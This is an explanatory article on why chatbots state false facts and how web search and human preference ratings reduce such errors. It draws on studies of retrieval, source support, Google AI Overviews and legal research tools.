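# Web search and human ratings as remedies for factual errors in chatbots

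## Factual errors in chatbots and the two remedies

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a large neural network trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. Chatbots write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. False statements are written in the same confident style as true ones, so the wording does little to help readers spot them. Developers have relied mostly on two remedies: letting the chatbot search the web and answer from what it finds, and training it on people's ratings of its answers.

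These errors are usually called hallucinations, a word with two senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning shifted. In early work on translation and summarising, a hallucination was output that the source text did not support, even if it happened to be correct. Later the word came to mean fluent content that is wrong about the world. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. A usable definition has to cover both senses, so a hallucination here is a plausible statement by a chatbot that is false or that nothing it has read supports.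 A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which sense it is based on and what it is a share of.

### What a language model learns from text

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, in which the model reads text and predicts each next word. The training procedure adjusts the network to give the actual next word a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false, and has to approximate the overall pattern. This works well for spelling and brackets, which follow rules, but badly for arbitrary facts. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program could learn to predict them, however advanced it was.

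Some errors are mistakes and half-truths that models repeat from their training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even when every training example is valid. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the share of statements this classifier gets wrong on a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of obscure people, the classifier gets many statements wrong, so the model must also make many errors when it writes.

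### The share of facts seen only once

For arbitrary facts, the same work extends a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala to estimate a minimum error rate. A model with no training beyond pretraining should err on at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

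The share of facts that appear only once in the text matters because it estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the text never mentioned, which nobody can count directly. This does not mean that the model forgets whatever it saw only once. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, then roughly a fifth of the next ones will be new. The model has no grounds for preferring any of the 365 possible dates for a new birthday, so a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

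The version of the work that *Nature* published, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also gives the exact bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays, the term 2/m subtracts about half a percentage point. The term with N subtracts about 12 points at a million examples but only about 1.5 at a hundred million, so "at least 20%" is a fair rounding only for a large body of text. The bound is close to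 the best possible, because one can build a calibrated model whose error rate hardly exceeds s.

Because of δ, the result covers only the model before further training. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, with a large δ, because its training text is not written that way. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Later training can raise it again and remove errors, although the tests developers use to compare models tend to reward guessing.

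Simulations by Miao and Kearns, which varied how much of the training set was new, support the prediction, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). However, the bound is only a minimum. References have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though books and articles are mentioned many times and one would therefore expect few invented ones. Kalai and his co-authors suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Other errors don't come from missing facts. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters harder.

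### Misconceptions, inventions and outdated statements

Falsehoods differ in where they come from, and a remedy that works on one may do little for another.

Some factual errors are misconceptions that the model has picked up from people. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. When they asked OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. They call such answers imitative falsehoods. The training text makes these answers likely, so a model that imitates the text better will produce more of them. The largest models of that time were generally the least truthful. When asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

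Unlike misconceptions, inventions are errors that no one has ever written down. In May 2025 Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT replied "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, with different universities and years. In *WebGPT*, a paper on an early OpenAI system that browsed the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of error by whether unlimited data would remove them. Misconceptions would remain, because the training objective rewards them. Inventions, which include most hallucinations, are failures to meet that objective.

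Chatbots also make errors by repeating statements that used to be true. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It answered yes, but Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, after the model's training text ended. Training text cannot prevent this kind of error, even if all of it was accurate when it was written.

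### True, and supported by a source

Luna gave that false answer with web search switched on. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an old article from a respectable source, PayPal's own site.

A claim is supported, or grounded, if the cited source backs it up, whether or not the source is right. The standard test comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s passes the test for a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In their example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph does not give his age at the release, but a listener would agree that according to it he was 25, since the test allows simple reasoning from the passage. The test does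 not cover whether the passage is correct, and Rashkin and her co-authors leave the quality of sources to separate measures.

So a claim can be true or supported by its source without being both. A chatbot that correctly names the capital of France but cites an unrelated page has made a true claim without support. WebGPT once answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", which is false but has plenty of support on the web. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) write in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

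Listeners could disagree about whether the article supports the PayPal answer. Rashkin and her co-authors attach a time to each statement, so a listener who noticed the article's age might not agree that it supports a claim about August 2026, while one who missed the date would. Studies also differ in what they count as supported. Menick and his co-authors told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so the raters' own knowledge can affect a score that is supposed to be about the source.

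### How search and ratings should help

In retrieval-augmented answering, a program sends a query to a search engine or a fixed collection of documents and puts text from the results into the model's input, next to the question. The model then writes its answer from that text. This supplies facts that the model lacks, so it should help most with outdated statements, and with invented answers when some page has the real one. On questions whose answers had changed after training, Luna was right 23.3% of the time without search and 93.5% with it, excluding questions it declined in the search condition. Hu, Singh and colleagues tested 13 models on real questions about fast-changing facts in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026). Search raised every model's overall accuracy, by between 2 and 31 percentage points. However, search can still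 return outdated pages, because they stay online beside new ones, and it can't supply a birthday that no page lists. WebGPT's results suggest that it repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3 did, even though the web is full of them. Nakano and his co-authors attribute this to the search engine's filtering and to their own instructions to prefer trustworthy sources.

The other remedy uses human ratings to improve the answers users see. A rater, someone the developer pays or invites to judge answers, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. That choice is a preference rating. The developer uses thousands of these ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters would score an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher under the reward model. A simpler option, best-of-n,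 leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot produces n answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Raters favour answers they judge accurate, so ratings should help most with misconceptions that raters recognise. The 2025 paper by Kalai and his co-authors lists several studies in which training after pretraining reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Ratings help with invented facts only when raters catch them, and the WebGPT team found that its raters had trouble spotting subtle ones. Ratings also provide no information about events that happened after they were collected.

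Each remedy therefore covers part of what the other misses, but developers combined them for a more practical reason, which was to make answers easier to rate. A rater who has to decide whether a claim is true without seeing a source may need expertise or an hour of research. OpenAI noted in its announcement of WebGPT that claims can be technical, subjective or vague. If the answer quotes a source, raters and readers can compare the claim with the quotation. This is much easier to do and to write clear instructions for, so raters agree more often and the reward model learns more from each rating. However, raters then judge whether the source supports the claim, while the developer cares whether the claim is true, and somebody still has to decide which sources deserve trust.

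### From retrieval-augmented generation to chatbots with search

Programs that look things up before they answer are older than today's chatbots. IBM's Watson worked this way when it beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The modern versions began in 2020 with REALM and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation). Both turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then fetch the passages whose numbers best match the question's. In both systems, the part that fetches and the part that answers are trained together.

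The next systems found pages through a commercial search engine, which covers the whole web and stays up to date. WebGPT used Microsoft's Bing in 2021, and GopherCite, the DeepMind system built by Menick and colleagues, used Google Search in 2022. Both were also trained on preference ratings, so they were the first full examples of the two remedies together. OpenAI introduced search in ChatGPT in 2024. By 2026, Hu and colleagues could compare GPT, Gemini and Claude models with search on and off, and Walters and colleagues described web search as a tool that deployed assistants often use.

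A chatbot that cites web pages produces an answer in several steps, and a falsehood can enter at any of them. The chatbot has to decide whether to search, find the right pages, and write an answer that those pages support. Raters compare its answers, and training on their choices changes how it writes, sometimes in favour of answers that only look correct. Automatic checkers can do part of the raters' work, and further training can teach the chatbot to say when it does not know. The remaining questions are how many errors get through when some web pages are wrong and others are planted to mislead, and whether readers ever open the sources.

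## Deciding when to search and finding the right pages

A chatbot with web search first decides whether a question needs a search. If it does, the chatbot writes a query, gets back a ranked list of pages, reads some of them, and then either searches again or stops and writes its answer. WebGPT did this in a simple form. Nakano and colleagues gave the model a text-only browser with commands to send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, go back, or end the search. After each command, the model received a new summary containing the question, its quotes so far and the text on the screen, which it used to choose the next command. After at most 100 actions, it wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted.

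Errors at these steps compound. Suppose a chatbot searches 95% of the time when it should, finds the right page in 90% of those searches, and reads that page correctly 90% of the time. Then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of its answers are right, although no step fails more than one time in ten. If the chatbot always searched when it should, the total would rise only to 81%, while if it always found the right page, the total would rise to 85.5%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because this calculation counts every failure as a wrong answer, and a chatbot that misses the page sometimes knows or guesses the answer anyway.

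### Whether to search

Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so most chatbots do not search for every question. An automated system decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context, and the companies do not disclose how it works. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, described one failure in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Hours after US forces attacked Caracas in January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* attributed this to the model's training text, which ended in September 2024. But when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained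 the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

Perplexity, a search chatbot, also denied the capture. A spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. These answers are to a single question, and many more reports were available by 5 January, so we can't use them to estimate how often chatbots skip a search they need.

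In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well models decide when to search. They had seven models describe 500 entities from real ChatGPT conversations, and used another language model to check the claims in each description. Each model did the task without search, with forced search, and with a free choice of whether to search. The researchers compared the first two results for each entity to calculate the score a model would get if it searched only when searching helped. The table shows results for four of the models, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

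| Model | No search | Forced search | Own choice (how often it searched) | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |

Forcing every model to search did at least as well as letting it choose, for all seven models. The gain was large for Mistral, which never chose to search, and only one point for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test. GPT-5.5 could have reached its best possible score, 0.94, by searching for 39% of the entities. That is barely more than it did search for, so it mostly fell short by searching for the wrong ones. Some of the gap may be luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the best possible score always takes the better of two runs.

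Forced search falls short of the best possible score because some searches make answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the entities accurately without search, and forced search made 32% of those descriptions noticeably less accurate. It improved 44% of the other 350. The search tool returned only titles and short extracts from up to five pages, so a tool that opened the pages might have done less harm.

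Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether the model would need help. When this classifier decided when to search, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.76, the same as with forced search, while searching for only 72% of the entities. Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Developers who use a closed model cannot apply this method because they lack access to the model's internals.

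### Writing the query and ranking the pages

The older way to rank pages is by keywords. The standard formula, BM25, scores a page higher the more of the query's words it contains. It gives rare words more weight than common ones and corrects for page length. It can miss a page on "myocardial infarction" when the query says "heart attack".

Ranking by embeddings avoids this problem. Embeddings are the lists of numbers, or vectors, that RAG compares, and a neural network gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. In RAG, the probability of choosing passage z for query x grows with the exponential of the inner product of their vectors:

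p(z | x) = exp(d(z) · q(x)) / Σ exp(d(z′) · q(x))

Here d(z) is the passage's vector, q(x) is the query's, and the sum runs over all candidate passages z′. To get the inner product, the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If three passages have inner products of 3, 2 and 0 with the query, their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A passage is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose inner product is 1 lower. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the vectors, training can gradually raise the probabilities of passages that lead to correct answers.

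A developer can also leave the ranking to a commercial search engine, as Nakano and colleagues did, and train the model to use it. But nobody outside the search company can see how the engine ranks pages, and its results keep changing. When an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the search engine or the model caused the error.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages. A question might ask for a person who matches five separate descriptions, and human annotators confirmed that pages in the collection support the answer. Each model tested acts as an agent, planning and running its own searches. Ranking pages with an embedding model instead of BM25 raised the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly from 55.9% to 70.1%, and GPT-4.1's share from 14.6% to 35.4%. The agents also made slightly fewer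 searches when the ranking was better.

In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) used the same questions and found that much of BM25's disadvantage came from its settings. Chen and colleagues had ranked whole web pages, which average more than 5,000 words, with settings that did not correct properly for length. With suitable settings, BM25 became highly competitive. BM25 beat the embedding models in most cases when Meng and colleagues cut the pages into passages of at most 250 words.

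This is partly because agents tend to write queries as strings of keywords, with exact phrases in quotation marks. Such queries suit BM25, but many embedding models were trained on questions in ordinary language. When Meng and colleagues had a model rewrite each query as a natural question before the search, both embedding-based ranking and re-ranking improved significantly.

Re-ranking adds a second, slower model that reorders the top results by reading each one together with the query. One such model, monoT5, outputs "true" or "false" for whether a passage is relevant, and the probability of "true" is the passage's score. With BM25 alone, the small open model gpt-oss-20b reached 57.2% accuracy, the best result Meng and colleagues got without re-ranking. With BM25 and monoT5 it reached 68.9%, close to what the much stronger GPT-5 had achieved with embeddings. A developer who can't afford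 a bigger model may therefore gain a lot from better ranking.

### How many searches, and how much of each page

A system that searches only once depends entirely on its first query. In *SAGE* (2026), a test of search for research agents, the open model Search-R1 searched only 1.1 to 1.2 times per question, and its results depended mainly on the wording of the first query and on the ranking method. On a set of questions from Chen and colleagues, Search-R1 got 3.9% right using the BM25 ranking method, while GPT-5 with the same method ran about 23 searches per question and got 55.9%. GPT-5 is also a far stronger model, so the extra searches account for only part of the difference. But for questions like these, even the best ranking methods struggle to find the relevant pages from the original question alone. An agent that searches repeatedly can look up one clue, learn a name from the results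 and use it in the next query.

For easier questions, extra searches stop helping sooner. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's o4-mini run from 0 to 19 searches. Most of the improvement came with the first search, and accuracy levelled off at around seven searches. They also calculated a weighted token count per correct response, adding up the tokens (chunks of text) that a model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read, and 500 for each search. This figure kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. Across six models, it was 3.6 times as high when they searched a noisy collection of web text as when they searched an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia.

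The agent also has to read enough of each page. Chen and colleagues gave their agents only the first 512 tokens, a few hundred words, of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, this limit cut off the answer on every page that contained it. When Meng and colleagues gave agents a tool for opening the full page, accuracy generally improved and the agents needed fewer searches. The tool was slightly harmful when the search already returned passages from anywhere in a page, probably because it added little the agent could not already find. A model may also fail to use such a tool, as GPT-5.6 Luna's outdated answer about PayPal showed.

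### A test on the day's news in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in commercial products from 9 to 22 February 2026 for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They collected articles daily from six regional BBC services, whose journalists write their own stories instead of translating English ones. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service. Each question had five options and asked about a specific detail, such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks. Six models with their own web search then answered all 2,100 questions, usually within a day of publication. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each language.

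| Language | Average of six models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.3 | 96.6 | 88.6 | 74.3 |
| Turkish | 90.0 | 96.3 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Russian | 89.9 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 68.3 |
| Arabic | 89.2 | 97.7 | 87.4 | 70.6 |
| French | 88.9 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 72.0 |
| Hindi | 79.3 | 90.0 | 75.4 | 54.6 |

Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also averaged over 90%. These scores are higher than a user would see, because the answer options help the models. In a test on one day in April, removing the options from the same questions lowered accuracy from 86.9% to about 70%. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had a small advantage on questions it wrote.

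Every model did worst in Hindi, even though all of them read and write it well. Their searches often returned English pages on the same subject that gave different details. One BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10–12%, and the models answered from the English sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, though with only 3.1% of citations. The test probably made the gap look larger because all the queries came from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English results, and because BBC Hindi covers more local news, on which the models did worse in every language.

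Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Together these are 71.5% of the errors, or about 8.5% of all answers. Only about 2.3% of all answers went wrong because the chatbot misread what it had found, attached it to the wrong person or date, or overrode it with information from its training. Most of the other errors were correct answers marked wrong because the scoring program could not read their format. The sorting was imprecise, and all three models disagreed on 9.4% of the errors. It also can't distinguish errors caused by a bad search engine from those caused by a badly written query.

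Access to pages matters too. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its pages without permission. Claude and the two GPT models almost never cited it, while Grok cited it in 28.5% of answers. The others had to find the same facts elsewhere, and often did. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also suggests that finding evidence is harder for models than using it. In that study, 15 models rated more than 6,000 claims already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models did poorly even with web search, but better with evidence selected for them.

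### Questions that contain a false detail

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how chatbots handle such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues took English questions from four of the days and changed one detail in each. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, but the option matching the article's wording described the nine people who died. The researchers added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

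Suzgun and colleagues tested four models, which scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions. On versions altered to include a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 only 19%, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers think the models accept the user's version of events and then look for information that fits it, so the search query may already contain the error.

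Noticing the false detail did not ensure a correct answer. Claude pointed it out in 78% of cases but often still chose a wrong option, while Grok noticed it in only 59% and had the highest score. Each model answered 100 questions, all designed to mislead, so the test does not measure how often ordinary memory errors lead to wrong answers. The results do suggest that a high score on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle a question with a false detail.

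### When the pages do not contain the answer

Sometimes none of the pages a chatbot finds contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes such cases possible to study by defining context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the page says only that Ali lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the page adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, the context becomes sufficient.

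Unlike checking whether a source supports a claim, checking whether a page is sufficient doesn't require an answer, so a program can do it before the chatbot writes anything. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. A page can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false, just as it can support a false claim.

On those 115 examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82–86% of the questions correctly when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they answered only 10–23% correctly, declined 50–62%, and got the rest wrong (15% of the questions for GPT-4o and 40% for Gemini). Adding pages can also make a model less likely to decline. In another test from the same paper, Claude declined 84.1% of questions without pages and 52% with them.

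If a chatbot declined whenever the context was insufficient, it would withhold many correct answers. On standard test questions, models were right 35–62% of the time without sufficient context. Some of these questions needed only a yes or no, some pages supplied a missing link in what the model already knew, and often the model had learned the answer in training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the model decline when the combined score was too low. For the same share of questions answered, Gemini was over 5 percentage points more accurate on one set of questions with this method than with its confidence estimate alone. On another set, the check added nothing for the smaller model Gemma.

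These models date from 2024, but Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine models, including o4-mini and Kimi K2. Half of the questions in their study had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Only 13–22% of the documents the models found for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. When all the documents did, the models declined about 90% of the time or more.

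In six of the models, telling the model that it may decline raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding a few examples of good refusals raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases.

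## Writing an answer that the sources support

A chatbot that has found the right page can still misstate what is on it. This is a content error, in which the citation leads to a real source that does not contain what the answer attributes to it. The benchmark HalluHard counts content errors separately from reference errors, in which the source does not exist or the citation describes it wrongly. Content errors are harder to notice because the link works and the page is about the right subject.

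### One claim from page to verdict

In spring 2026, one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked claims like this one in two steps. A language model first split each summary into atomic claims, each stating one fact and naming its subject in full. The same model then compared every claim with the full text of the pages that the summary cited. According to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit, so the model rated the claim "incorrect". "Orbits" probably began as a paraphrase of "loops around", which is close in everyday English, but a spacecraft on a flyby passes the Moon once and comes back.

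The table shows all five verdicts, with the share of claims that received each.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gave 2023, another 2024) |
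| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are on AXS |

### One in nine claims in AI Overviews

The last three verdicts account for 11.0% of the claims. Xu and his co-authors entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google showed an Overview for 7,583 of them. They could check 98,020 claims. When two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98 and found the other two too lenient.

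An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so a modest error rate per claim affects most answers. The sources supported every claim in only 41.9% of the Overviews.

The 11% figure is probably too high. The researchers' program did not read social media pages, and 60% of the "incorrect" and "omitted" claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the figure would fall to 5.3%. Some pages had also changed by the time the program fetched them. Fewer than half of the claims about weather and climate had support, mostly because forecasts had changed since Google wrote the summaries.

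Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims matched them, so better sources alone would not solve the problem.

### Unsupported claims that are true

Coachella tickets may well be available on AXS, even though no cited page mentions it. Xu and colleagues tested only whether the sources supported the statements, so their 11% figure is not a rate of false statements.

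At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi checked both accuracy and support. It ran searches using SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. In early 2026, about 91% of the Overviews it could assess contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. About half gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited text did not support. According to Search Engine Land, accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, while the share of correct answers that lacked full support grew from 37% to more than half.

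This is good evidence that right answers are often poorly supported. It is weaker evidence that the unsupported claims are true, because Oumi checked only the fact each question asked for, not the extra details around it.

Oumi also found support for only 67% of claims, compared with 89% in the larger study. One likely reason is that Oumi checked claims against the passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and his co-authors used whole pages. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble real searches.

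### How legal research tools misread cases

Lawyers need answers that are true and sources that support them. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers in the United States, sell chatbots that retrieve case law before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

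Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these products in spring 2024 with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that the tools got wrong, and they scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was correct but had no citations.

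LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. The same company's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). So retrieval helped, but far less than the advertising suggested. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make an error.

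The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that Practical Law was not a fair substitute. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times but then granted it, and the figures above include the result. The questions were deliberately hard, and the publishers have since updated their products, so these percentages do not describe the tools on sale today.

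The individual errors are still instructive, because Magesh and colleagues compared each one with the case it cited:

- **Reversed meaning.** Westlaw's tool wrote that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as returning part of the loan money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite.
- **Wrong speaker.** The tool wrote that a court had recognised players' "full intellectual property protection" for what they made in the game *Second Life*. The phrase is in the judgment, but the judge was describing an announcement by the defendant.
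- **Lost qualification.** Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck that law down.
- **Merged sources.** Lexis+ AI presented the rule from one California case as current law and cited a later case, which had overturned it.

Faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. Some errors had several causes, but the figures suggest that Westlaw's developers had more to gain from improving how their tool reasoned about the retrieved text, and LexisNexis's from improving retrieval.

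Ordinary search produces the same kind of error. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism site, but its Overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. An outsider cannot tell whether the model misread the page or relied on a stronger association from its training.

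### When the page contradicts what the model learned

Each word a model writes depends on both its input and what it learned in training. To test which has more influence when the two conflict, researchers put a sentence such as "The capital of France is London" before a question. Earlier research found that models often kept the memorised fact, according to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026). Keeping it is right when the supplied text is wrong, as in this example, but is a mistake when the text comes from a web page newer than the training text.

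*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text was least likely to change a model's answer on facts that vary over time or that people dispute. This is awkward because keeping up with changing facts is a main reason to search.

Developers have no simple way to make a model follow the page. Some researchers looked for one in the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They found heads that seemed to make the model rely on its memory and others that seemed to make it rely on the page. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises later work which found that heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between memory and page changes slightly.

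Current products seem to use sources accurately when the page states a short answer. In the six-language news test, few answers were wrong because the chatbot misread or overrode what it had found. Rules with exceptions may be harder. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text about a general rule than about an exception may apply the rule even when the retrieved case concerns the exception.

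### From invented links to unsupported reports

In March 2025 the Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify the source of a news excerpt, as described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so the task was easy for a search engine.

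Nolan (2025) reported in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that the tools were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Some tools invented links, and others cited copies of an article instead of the original. Licensing content to AI companies did not guarantee publishers accurate citations.

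Broken and invented links are much less of a problem in recent tests. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. Finding links for one's own report is a different task from tracing an excerpt, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of the improvement.

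The claims themselves did much worse. The share supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The study did not check whether the unsupported claims were true.

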